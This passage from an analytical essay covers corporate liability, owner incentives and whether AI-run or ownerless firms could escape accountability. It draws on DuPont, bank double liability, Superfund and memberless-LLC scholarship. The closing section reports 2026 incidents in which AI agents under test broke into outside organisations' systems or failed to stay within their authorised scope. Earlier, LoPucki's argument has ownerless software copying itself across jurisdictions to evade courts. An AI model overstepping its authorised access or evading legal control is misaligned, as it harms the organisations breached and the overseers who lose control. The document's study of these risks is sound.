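- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they could show any illness.
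- The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study with 65,000 participants, which helped to link the chemical to disease.

If each of these had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. That is only a rough guide, because it covers just the route by which the truth came out. It could have come out in other ways, and an employee of 3M, DuPont's supplier, did report concerns about the chemical to the regulator. The 19 percent threshold would also fall to about 9 percent if DuPont had expected to lose another $100 million worth of business. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that they can't establish what odds the executives had in mind. Their conclusion that polluting "may very well have been" best for shareholders is plausible but not proved.

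DuPont was not judgment-proof, so more capital would not have changed its decision. Its case resembles the earlier example in which victims trace few accidents to the firm responsible, but DuPont also gained from delay. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if it had paid ten years sooner, the legal costs would have been worth $255 million in 1984 and the threshold would have dropped to 7.4 percent. The company had some control over both the delay and the odds of having to pay. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Copies of a 1994 memo on the chemical were numbered, and recipients had to return them for shredding.

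Owners could not have objected to something they knew nothing about. Shapira and Zingales found no sign in the documents that DuPont's directors or chief executives took an active part. The lawyer who questioned the chief executive under oath believed afterward that the executive had not known the worst at the time. If the people at the top did not know, a pension fund had little chance of finding out. Yet the executives and directors had a financial interest in the share price. In 1984, a bonus plan tied to the company's earnings covered most of the board, and executives held about 1.5 million stock options.

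Shapira and Zingales doubt that a shareholder vote would have prevented the water pollution. They argue that one large shareholder stood to lose too much money from curbing it, and that executives would probably have withheld the facts from the other shareholders. The second reason is more convincing. In the 2017 voting model, any informed shareholder with λ above about 5 percent would have voted for the incinerator, because it cost $18.8 million and could prevent harm worth $369 million. In the 2022 model, even an investor with a fifth of the shares would have needed a λ of only about 1 percent. Shareholders with ordinary scruples might therefore have stopped the pollution if they had known about it.

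This is only one company, which Shapira and Zingales chose partly because its size and good name made it an unlikely offender, so it can't show how often such strategies are profitable. But it shows that a company can have valuable assets, a good reputation and a distinguished board, and still have owners who don't restrain its harmful strategies.

### Owners with the power to act

Private-equity funds don't have the teacher's difficulties. A fund pools investors' money, buys whole companies, usually with a lot of debt, and tries to sell them at a profit within several years. It can demand any company record and replace the managers. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when these funds bought American nursing homes. The funds' share of skilled nursing facilities rose from less than 1 percent in 2005 to 9 percent in 2015,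 according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*.

A simple comparison of death rates would be misleading, because the funds might buy unusual homes and the homes might then admit different patients. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), addresses both problems. It compares changes within the same homes, so that a home that was already worse would not distort the result. It also compares deaths among patients who live near a private-equity home and those who live farther away. People who live closer are likelier to go there, so if distance doesn't otherwise affect their health, the difference in deaths reveals the effect of the home itself.

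Gupta and colleagues found that private-equity purchases of nursing homes raised patient mortality by 11 percent, even though the homes took in patients with lower health risks afterward. Declines in nurse staffing and compliance with care standards help explain the increase. The 2021 version of the study estimated a 10 percent increase, which *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* translated into 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

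The 11 percent figure applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and may not hold for others. In the working paper, Gupta and colleagues call the effects of private equity "nuanced", with bad outcomes for a subset of patients. Still, more patients died under these owners, who had control and a large stake and could easily have learned about staffing.

Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, compared greenhouse gas emissions and environmental penalties at American companies. Independent private firms polluted less and incurred fewer penalties than similar public ones, as amoral drift would predict. Private firms with financial backers, such as private-equity funds, did no better than public firms. The firms may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the kind of owner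 matters as well as the size of the stake.

Some owners have given up a lot of money to stop harming others. In 1758 the Philadelphia Quakers required their members to stop holding slaves. Broccardo and colleagues cite later historians who found that the financial sacrifice was substantial, although Adam Smith had suspected that the Quakers could afford it because they had few slaves. Those slaveholders knew what they were doing to other people, they could end it themselves, and their religious community demanded that they do so.

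A larger stake gives an investor more power to stop harm, but also a larger share of the cost of stopping it. An investor who owned a millionth of DuPont would have paid $18.80 towards the incinerator and had almost no say in whether to build it. A sole owner could have ordered it immediately, but would have paid the full $18.8 million. Such an owner has a strong financial reason to prevent harm that quickly costs the firm money, such as a fire in its own plant. When the harm is slow, scattered and hard to trace, the same owner has a stronger financial reason than any smaller investor to let it continue, and only conscience or the law provides a reason to stop it.

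The single owner of an AI-managed firm under the Delaware draft could be in that position. If she learned of a harmful strategy, she would not have to persuade millions of other shareholders to stop it, but she alone would lose the profit from it.

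## What happened when owners' liability was raised or lowered?

DuPont's shareholders could lose only what they had invested, so the company's history can't show how its owners would have behaved if they had owed more. Several changes in American law come close to an experiment on that question because they raised or lowered what owners or managers would owe after a failure. Economists compared the affected firms with similar firms under a different rule.

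### Double liability for bank shareholders

Until the 1930s most American bank shareholders had double liability, which meant that if their bank failed they could owe up to the par value (face value) of their shares on top of losing their investment. Someone with shares of $200 par value in a failed bank lost whatever the shares had been worth and could owe depositors and other creditors another $200. Senator John Sherman, who helped design the national banking system of 1864, said the rule was meant to keep a bank's owners and directors out of "hazardous operations" (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021, *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*).

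Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 80, and its shareholders originally paid in 20. As in the earlier example of risk shifting, it can keep its assets at 100 or take a gamble that leaves them at 130 or 50 with equal probability.

| Shareholders receive | Safe choice | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | 20 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Double liability | 20 | 50 | −20 | 15 |

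Shareholders prefer the gamble under limited liability but the safe choice under double liability. The extra liability stays the same as the bank weakens. If bad loans wipe out half of the shareholders' 20, limited liability leaves them only 10 to lose, but double liability still exposes them to losing up to 20 more. Double liability discourages gambling less at a bank that started with little capital. With 10 paid in and debts of 90, shareholders would still gamble under double liability, because the gamble would bring them 15 on average, against 10 from the safe choice.

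The threat also depends on whether anyone can collect. The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found in their 1992 history of the rule that receivers, the officials who wind up failed banks, collected a little over half of what they demanded from shareholders. If the shareholders in the table expected to pay only half, the gamble would bring them 20 on average, the same as the safe choice. Shareholders couldn't easily escape liability by selling their shares, because those who sold after the bank got into trouble remained liable. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (2021), a paper from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, puts the assessments between 1865 and 1937 at $95 million. The assessments helped reduce depositors' losses, but that alone doesn't show that the prospect of paying made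 banks safer.

### Neighbouring states in the Great Depression

Aldunate and colleagues tested whether it did. National banks had double liability everywhere, but in 1928 nine states still gave shareholders of the banks they chartered ordinary limited liability. The researchers compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks of similar size in neighbouring states with different rules, such as Connecticut and Massachusetts, or Missouri and Kentucky. They chose pairs in the same Federal Reserve district where national banks had failed at similar rates, so that banks on both sides would have faced similar shocks.

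Between 1929 and February 1933, about 37 percent of the limited-liability banks closed for good, suspended business for a time, had to raise new capital or had to let another bank take them over, compared with just under 29 percent of the double-liability banks. If the liability rule made no difference, a gap this large (8.4 percentage points) would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. Most of the gap came from takeovers, a common way to deal with a failing bank. Limited-liability banks were 69 percent more likely to be taken over and 20 percent more likely to close permanently.

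Double liability helps test the argument about owners because shareholders paid only after their bank had failed. Their money couldn't have kept the bank open, as extra capital might have, so the gap suggests that people behaved differently. In 1928, the two groups of banks had borrowed about equally heavily and held similar amounts of cash. Aldunate and colleagues infer that limited-liability banks made loans whose extra risk didn't show on their balance sheets, or gambled more after their first losses. They couldn't observe this directly, but bank records are consistent with it. Overdue loans explain much more of the difference in permanent closures than heavy withdrawals do.

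The main weakness is that the rule varied by state and the study covers only twelve states, so something else about the limited-liability states could have caused the trouble. Aldunate and colleagues collected data on capital requirements, lending restrictions, branching rules and the quality of state regulators, and found no consistent difference between the two groups of states. Allowing for all of these together reduces the gap to 6.3 points. They also used national banks to subtract the effect of local economic conditions. That widens the gap to 10 points but makes it less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

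Earlier studies disagree. Aldunate and colleagues report that Richard Grossman (2001), who examined whole states between 1892 and 1930, found more failures under limited liability in normal times but fewer in banking crises. A study of banks before 1863 found that limited-liability banks were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837, with no clear difference in calmer years. A county-level study of 1929 to 1933 found no significant relation. The comparison of individual banks in neighbouring states deserves more weight than averages for whole states or counties, though it hasn't settled the matter.

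The results may be mixed partly because depositors and bankers adjusted to the rule. Depositors who could collect from shareholders had less reason to watch the bank and might accept lower interest rates. The economist Bodenhorn found that banks borrowed more after a change from single to double liability. The Cato Institute cites Macey and Miller's finding that double-liability banks could apparently operate with less capital. The extra borrowing may therefore have offset some of the safety that the rule created.

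It is also unclear which shareholders restrained the banks. Bank managers and directors typically owned many shares in this period, so double liability meant that the people who approved the loans could lose more of their own money. The results could have occurred even if outside shareholders did nothing. Many shareholders billed during the Depression had played no part in running their banks, and their resentment helped to end the rule after 1933, when federal deposit insurance took over the protection of depositors.

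### Bankers who married after a change in the law

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) comes closer to isolating the managers. It examines New England bankers between 1867 and 1880, when states were changing the law on married women's property. Under the old rules, much of what a bride owned passed to her husband, and his creditors could take it. The new laws protected the property of women who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers with the same job and household wealth could therefore have very different amounts to lose, depending on when they married.

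Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more, made riskier loans, made more fraudulent loans and were slower to admit losses. When a long depression began in 1873, they lost more capital and deposits than other banks did.

Bankers did not choose their wedding dates at random, and those who married later were probably younger, which might have led them to take more risks under any law. But Koudijs and colleagues found the strongest effects among bankers whose liability had fallen most, which age alone would not easily explain. Of all the studies here, theirs is the most direct evidence that personal liability restrains risk-taking, because the people whose liability changed made the decisions themselves.

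### Parent companies and polluting subsidiaries

Unlike bank depositors, people who live near a toxic dump did not choose the firm that put them at risk. A 1998 Supreme Court ruling let economists study a change in liability for that kind of harm.

The 1980 federal law known as Superfund makes the "owners or operators" of a toxic site pay for cleaning it up. Cleaning up a priority site costs an average of $43 million, more than many subsidiaries can pay. The federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay instead. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to control it, while others required grounds for veil piercing. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent now pays only if a court can pierce the veil or if the parent itself operated the polluting facility.

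The ruling reduced parent companies' liability in about half the country and changed little in the other half. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in the two areas between 1994 and 2003. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, so that a change in one company's fortunes or in the use of one chemical would not distort the result.

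In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than other plants. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce waste. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so the plants apparently produced as much as before but took less care with their waste. Their owners had less to lose, as in the example of the chemical plant's valve, and so spent less on preventing harm.

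The details support this interpretation. Pollution rose mainly at financially weak subsidiaries, where a cleanup bill was most likely to exceed what the subsidiary could pay. The increase was also concentrated among parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, and among those whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price. Investors seem to have understood that the case could benefit parent companies, since shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1 percent around the oral arguments.

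Companies report these emissions themselves and could misreport them. However, an audit by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that plants' estimates were within 3 percent of the auditors' in most industries, so misreporting probably does not explain the result. The comparison is also imperfect because plants whose parents had broader liability were already doing more to reduce waste before 1998. This is consistent with liability encouraging care, but other regional differences could have contributed.

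The increase is modest, partly because the ruling removed only one of several restraints. The subsidiary remained liable up to the value of its assets, and a separate federal law still regulated waste at operating plants. The figures also don't measure how many people the extra waste harmed. In a later study, described by the Strategic Management Society, each extra layer of subsidiaries in a corporate group was associated with 39 percent higher toxic emissions. That figure is harder to interpret, because companies with dirtier businesses may have chosen to add more layers.

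The ruling may also have given parents a reason to leave waste handling to their subsidiaries, even when their own engineers would do it better. Appointing a subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting its general policies do not make a parent liable, but having one of its own employees run the polluting facility can.

### Hazardous work moves to small firms

If lawmakers raise a company's own liability but leave its owners' limited liability in place, the owners may respond by moving the dangerous work to another company. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this possibility for work that causes disease many years later. A large manufacturer could have a small supplier with few assets take over the stage of production that exposes workers to a carcinogen. The supplier may have closed by the time the workers fall ill.

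Ringleb and Wiggins studied small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability for such hazards grew. They linked the new liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found a similar pattern where employees worked with hazardous materials. Firms facing this liability were less likely to keep all stages of production in-house, and small firms did more of the industry's work.

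Both studies infer the motive from the kinds of firms in an industry. They do not track particular hazards from one company to another, and small firms may enter for ordinary reasons. For instance, if liability raises costs and prices, an industry may have room for new firms that can pay for accidents.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* gives a better idea of the net effect on pollution by comparing accidental releases across American states as they changed their liability rules for polluters. After allowing for the possibility that states' pollution problems influenced their choice of rule, the paper found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. Making companies liable for harm therefore seems to have helped overall, even if some of the danger moved to firms less able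 to pay for the harm they caused.

### California's unlimited liability

California went much further than double liability. According to Carney, its constitutions of 1849 and 1879 made shareholders liable for company debts in proportion to their holdings, and the rule lasted until 1931.

In the earlier example of the chemical company, a leak wiped out the shareholders' $60 million and left $240 million of claims unpaid. If the retired teacher held $200 of those shares directly, California's old rule would have made her liable for another $800, which would be unpleasant, but she wouldn't lose her house. Double liability would have cost her at most another $200 if that was the par value of her shares. Under California's rule, her portion would also be the same whether or not the other shareholders could pay, so she wouldn't have to worry about their wealth. This removes much of Easterbrook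 and Fischel's objection to unlimited liability, although victims would have to collect small sums from thousands of people.

In *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California* (2003), Mark Weinstein examined how share prices responded when California ended unlimited liability for shareholders. If investors had expected the rule to cost them much, prices should have risen, but he found little sign that they did. Perhaps investors thought large companies were unlikely to fail with big unpaid debts, or doubted that creditors would pursue small shareholders. Prices during the Depression were also volatile enough to hide a modest effect. His result suggests that unlimited liability doesn't necessarily deter investors, but share prices can't show whether the rule made companies more careful.

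### Large shareholdings and bank risk

The laws described so far changed what people owed beyond their investment, or how much of their wealth creditors could reach. Other studies concern people who had the usual limited liability but owned more shares. If a large stake were enough to make owners cautious, banks with powerful owners should have been the safest.

Luc Laeven and Ross Levine (2009) compared banks in 48 countries in *Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking* and found that banks took more risk when their shareholders had more power over management. They measured risk by how large a fall in profits would wipe out a bank's capital. The same regulation could raise or lower risk depending on who owned the bank. Investors who like risk may have chosen banks that already took more of it, so the comparison doesn't prove that powerful owners caused the risk, but it is evidence against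 the idea that a big owner normally restrains it.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) examined how nearly a hundred American banks fared in the 2008 financial crisis. It found no evidence that banks did better if their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. The executives hadn't sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and many lost enormous sums. These findings suggest that the executives believed in their strategies, and the prospect of losses doesn't deter people from risks they don't see.

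In *The Wages of Failure*, Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) challenged the view that the 2008 collapse of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers ruined their top executives. From 2000 onward, these executives had received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman from cash bonuses and share sales. These sums exceeded the value of the shares they had held at the start of the period, so they came out well ahead overall despite their losses at the end.

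Both accounts can be true, because an executive may lose a fortune in the final year after cashing out a larger one earlier. If most bank executives cashed out on this scale, they had less at stake than it appeared, and the crisis is weaker evidence of how executives behave when their own money is at risk. But Bebchuk and his co-authors studied only two banks, both of which had failed, so their figures can't establish what was typical.

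### Why more shares and more liability have different effects

The studies suggest that owners tend to take less risk when they are liable for more than they invested, but that a bigger stake under limited liability can lead them to take more. Both can be true because limited liability lets shareholders leave some losses to lenders. In the earlier example of a firm with assets of 100 and debts of 90, the gamble raised the shareholders' average return from 10 to 20 because the lenders bore most of the loss.

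Suppose the manager owns a fraction s of the shares and would lose a job worth J to her if the firm failed. Write L for what the shareholders together would owe after a failure, on top of their investment. The gamble fails half the time, so the manager's expected gain from taking it is

s × (10 − L/2) − J/2.

If the job is worth 2 and liability is limited, so that L is zero, a manager with 1 percent of the shares turns the gamble down, because she would gain 0.1 on her shares and lose 1 on average through the risk to her job. A manager with 30 percent takes it, because she would gain 3 and lose 1. The larger stake brings her interests closer to those of the other shareholders, who profit from the gamble in this firm.

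If the shareholders owed another 30 when the firm failed, the manager with 30 percent would expect to lose 1.5 on her shares and 1 through her job, so she would turn the gamble down. Each additional share makes the gamble more attractive to her when this extra liability, L, is below 20, and less attractive when it is above 20.

This result concerns who holds the shares when the firm's capital stays the same. Less debt would still lead the owners to prefer the safe project, as in the earlier example, so capital requirements can work even though concentrated ownership sometimes backfires.

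### From banks and factories to AI-run firms

Banks are unusual in how heavily they borrow. The state banks in Aldunate and colleagues' sample had debts averaging 82 percent of their assets in 1928, so a modest amount of extra risk could make one fail. A software company with hardly any debt has much less to gain from taking risks with lenders' money. It could still do far more harm to outsiders than it could pay for, but the bank studies measured financial distress, so they don't show how owners would respond to that danger.

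The pollution study is a closer match because it concerns subsidiaries controlled by a parent, harm to people who never dealt with the company, and precautions that the owner could pay for or neglect. An AI-managed firm under the Delaware draft would also have a single owner rather than scattered shareholders, who are hard to collect from and know little about the business. Greater liability would probably matter to such an owner if she could change the AI's instructions or how much it may spend on safety. But if courts applied the reasoning of *Bestfoods* to her, she might be safer from claims by setting a budget and general goals and leaving everything else to the AI.

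All of these studies also observed firms run by people. A banker could worry about losing his family's property, and plant managers could learn from the company's lawyers that a court had changed the rules. An AI manager has no personal wealth for creditors to take, so extra liability would have to work through the owner or through the AI's own concern for the firm's money. In a firm with no owners, doubling or removing the limit on owners' liability would not change what anyone stood to lose.

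## What is lost when no human owns or runs the firm?

Lawyers disagree about whether a firm can lawfully exist without owners. Their dispute centres on the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business. An LLC's owners, called members, have unusually broad freedom to arrange its management through a private contract, the operating agreement.

### Two companies that own each other

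Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that an LLC without members could act as a legal shell for software that earns and spends its own money. Under his technique, a founder sets up an LLC whose operating agreement commits it to following a particular program's decisions. She transfers the software and its computer to the company, then withdraws as its only member.

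LLC laws usually require a company with no members to dissolve, which is an obstacle to a firm without owners. Under the uniform act on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern (2019) argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the operating agreement can change or remove this period. New York, for example, allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement sets.

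In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Scherer (2018) objects that an LLC stops being an LLC once its last member leaves. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". He accepts only brief gaps between members and expects courts to reject anything longer as absurd.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replies that a general definition can't override a specific rule, and New York has a specific rule for companies with no members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit. Even a dissolved company continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years. Bayern also asks who would sue. Suppose a company run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that no human is behind the company.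 A court that wanted to undo the purchase would have to decide whom the purchase had wronged and who should now get the house.

Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but his examples of memberless companies are less persuasive. Most are companies that lawyers form in advance and hold until a client needs one. A law that lets a company exist before it has its first owner doesn't obviously let it run a business indefinitely after its last owner leaves.

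The founder can avoid this difficulty by creating two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and withdrawing from both. Each company then has one member, so the rule about memberless companies never applies. LoPucki doubts that a memberless LLC would survive, but accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* that this pair would. He thinks ordinary corporations could do the same, and tested part of the idea by forming BA 230 Corporation in Delaware, with a certificate that has an LLC manage it instead of a board of directors. Delaware's filing office registered the company, but a court might still reject the arrangement.

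Bayern also describes a company whose human owners can't change anything. A founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members, and requires 990 of them to agree to any change. For another small payment, twenty of them promise always to vote no. This company would satisfy a rule that every company must have human owners, although nobody in it could restrain the software.

*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states changed their business laws to accommodate firms run entirely by computer code. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have since denied AI legal personhood, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). These laws may not affect Bayern's technique, because it makes the company the legal person and treats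 the software only as the company's property.

A bill before the Ohio Legislature goes further and would void any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager. But an operating agreement can bind a company to follow a program's output without appointing the program to any position. The bill would also attribute an AI's property to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. According to the Legislature's analysis, "person" includes companies, so the responsible person could be the ownerless LLC itself.

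*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers another approach, based on how property law gives abandoned goods a new owner when nobody can trace the old one. This might suit software that copies itself across the internet. It fits Bayern's pair of companies less well, because each piece of software there has a company as its registered owner.

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki argues that controlling a company would give software a genuine legal identity. A program on its own could encrypt people's files and demand a ransom, but it couldn't lease a building, open a bank account or sue a customer who didn't pay. It could pose as a human, but that would require fraud, and the disguise would fail as soon as someone wanted to meet the person. With a company, the program could send human representatives, and nobody would find it odd if different people came to different meetings.

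He then argues that removing humans from control adds three dangers:

- **Ruthlessness.** Software without sympathy could use methods that even a callous person would reject.
- **Immunity to threats.** A person who plans to bomb a restaurant risks prison or death, and friends may talk him out of it. Software risks only the resources it spends, and doesn't fear capture.
- **Copying.** Software can set up another company, in some places within an hour, and put a copy of itself in charge. If three copies operate in three jurisdictions, a court that seizes the assets of one leaves the other two untouched.

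LoPucki predicts that such firms would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where these advantages over human-run firms are greatest. One of his examples, borrowed from Bitcoin enthusiasts, is a firm that matches customers with assassins and launders its fees through shell companies.

The prediction depends on who would launch such a firm. By LoPucki's definition, the founder gives up both ownership and control. He suggests several reasons why someone might do that, including terrorism, curiosity, escape from liability, and a dying person's wish to control how their money is used. Most criminals want to keep the money, so they would have little reason to create a firm that didn't pay them, but payments would give investigators a trail to follow. They would probably do better with an ordinary company that they secretly own. The prediction is therefore more plausible for terrorists and malicious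 pranksters than for organised crime. The firm in his example also needs human assassins, whom the police can arrest.

### Separating the missing owner from the missing manager

LoPucki compares ownerless firms with firms under human control, so the comparison removes human owners and human managers at the same time. Two other kinds of firm help to separate these changes. A nonprofit corporation with no shareholders or members, and a board that chooses its own successors, is run by people but has no owner. An AI-managed firm whose owner never looks at it has an owner but no human manager.

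| Feature of the ownerless firm | Nonprofit with a human board and no members | AI-managed firm with a passive owner | What the feature depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison is no threat to whoever decides | No | Yes | No human manager |
| Whoever decides has no fear of death or capture | No | Yes | No human manager |
| Whoever decides may lack sympathy | Less likely | Depends on the AI | No human manager, and how developers trained the AI |
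| The decision-maker can copy itself | No | Yes, but the copies may share an owner | Mainly no human manager |
| The company's name hides who is in control | Yes | Yes | Weak detection |
| Nobody inside can replace the decision-maker | No | No | No owner and no human board |

Most of LoPucki's concerns arise from the lack of a human manager rather than a human owner. A charity's directors can go to prison even though nobody owns the charity, and a passive owner's fear or sympathy has little effect on a company that software runs. Bayern argues that software with one willing human collaborator can already do nearly everything an ownerless firm could do. LoPucki's reply works only if that collaborator takes part in decisions. If she signs the forms and then ignores the company, it will behave much like an ownerless firm.

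LoPucki limits the claim about sympathy to software that nobody has programmed, explicitly or implicitly, to have it. He wrote in 2018, before developers trained widely used chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Only experiments can show whether such training holds up when an AI runs a business for profit.

Copying a firm depends partly on its ownership. To copy a human-run firm, someone has to recruit another manager or put the same person in charge of both. LoPucki notes that a shared controller gives courts a reason to treat several companies as one. A shared owner could give them a similar reason. A court might also connect companies that run the same software, but it would first have to discover that they do.

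People can already hide their identities behind companies without AI. LoPucki cites a *New York Times* investigation that found shell companies bought three-quarters of the homes sold for more than $5 million in Los Angeles over three years. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring many companies to report the people who own or control them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A register of controllers would expose human criminals as well as ownerless firms if someone checked the entries.

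Only the loss in the last row of the table requires both that no human owns the firm and that no human runs it. An owner who learns that the AI is dumping solvent can shut it down the same day, and so can a nonprofit's board. A firm with no human owner or manager has nobody inside it with that power. The state can still regulate, sue or dissolve it, as Bayern points out, but regulators usually know less than an owner could find out and need legal grounds to act.

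Having no owner may help victims in one way, because no shareholders can take out the firm's profits before anyone sues. The money stays available to pay claims unless the firm's rules send it elsewhere.

### The people who can go to prison

Criminal law mostly threatens people who make decisions. Don Blankenship ran Massey Energy, a listed coal company, when an explosion killed 29 miners at one of its mines in 2010. A jury later convicted him of conspiring to violate mine-safety standards, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. Massey's shareholders lost money, but none faced prison. American courts can even convict an officer of a food or drug company who didn't know about a violation but had the authority to prevent it.

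When an AI makes the decision, prosecutors may find nobody culpable enough to charge. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online market. In 2015 it bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, then returned everything except the drugs. Prosecutors could have charged the artists, who had chosen to send the program to an illegal market. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a program that buys supplies for student rooms, learns from its users that "necessities" can include ecstasy, and orders some. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, there may be no human culprit.

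Abbott and Sarch call such cases "Hard AI Crimes" and ask whether a court should punish the AI itself, for example by switching it off or reprogramming it. They find the idea coherent, since the law already punishes corporations, which have no minds either. Punishment might deter developers and would publicly condemn the act. But it could also hurt innocent people, confuse the idea of guilt and encourage claims that AI has rights. They therefore prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans, together with wider civil liability.

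Their preference suits the AI-managed firm better than the ownerless one, where the only human to charge may be a founder who left years ago. LoPucki argues that if the founder gave the software a general goal, such as earning money, and it later committed a crime, prosecutors might prove only that she launched it recklessly. An owner who tells her AI to make a profit and never asks how could make a similar defence. That defence wouldn't always succeed, because American courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if she knew it.

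Civil claims that depend on knowledge or intent face the same difficulty, as *AI Accountability from the Outside In* points out. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, reports a proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judge their conduct by objective standards. A court would ask what a reasonable decision-maker would have done, and wouldn't need to find knowledge or intent. This would make liability easier to establish but wouldn't restore the threat of prison.

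### Directors' duties without anyone to enforce them

Directors' fiduciary duties of care and loyalty protect outsiders only indirectly. Three people died in a 2015 listeria outbreak linked to the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors on the company's behalf because he alleged that they had no system for monitoring food safety. The threat of such lawsuits gives directors a reason to watch for harm to customers, although any damages go to the company.

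Legal scholars disagree about whether an AI could take on such duties. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024) argues that the answer depends on whether an AI can achieve the purposes for which the law imposes them. It proposes that AI systems serve as independent outside directors alongside humans, subject to adapted duties. Under this proposal, human directors could still question or report what the AI did.

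In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee (2026) considers firms managed by AI and argues that no firm should be run by something that isn't subject to duty and accountability. He wants owners to write fiduciary duties into the AI's contract, monitor it closely because they could be liable to third parties, and keep the power to remove it. All of these safeguards require an owner. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025), he would also bar AI managers from corporations and confine them to private firms such as LLCs, where the law doesn't require human managers. This would keep AI managers out of the largest companies, but Bayern's technique works best in LLCs.

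Even if the law imposed duties on an AI that ran an ownerless LLC, it's unclear who would enforce them. Members normally sue to enforce such duties, but the only member might be a second company run by the same software. Delaware lets creditors of an insolvent corporation sue its directors on its behalf, but its courts have refused creditors of an insolvent LLC the same right. The duties might therefore go unenforced until a bankruptcy trustee took over.

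### Employees who refuse or report

Employees often know more than owners and directors. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators detected much of the fraud, and that detection didn't depend mainly on investors, auditors or the SEC. Investors often lose money in such frauds, so they had a strong reason to look for them. They would probably do no better at finding harm to strangers that raises their profits.

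Suppose n employees know about a crime and each has an independent chance r of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If twenty employees know a firm's secret and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 percent chance that it comes out. If only two know, the chance is less than 10 percent. An AI-run firm with hardly any staff would therefore lose most of this protection, whoever owned it. The calculation overstates the chance of exposure in ordinary firms, because colleagues share the same reasons to keep quiet. DuPont's staff, for example, knew about the contaminated tap water, but the company still kept it secret for years.

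An ownerless firm would still need some people. In Bayern's example of software that runs vending machines, someone has to install and refill the machines, and the company would need a lawyer if anyone sued it. Any of these people could refuse a job or call the police. But contractors who each see one task are less likely to recognise a crime than a plant manager who sees the whole operation.

### The training pauses of 2026

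Executives at AI companies recently stopped valuable work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI dropped the October release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

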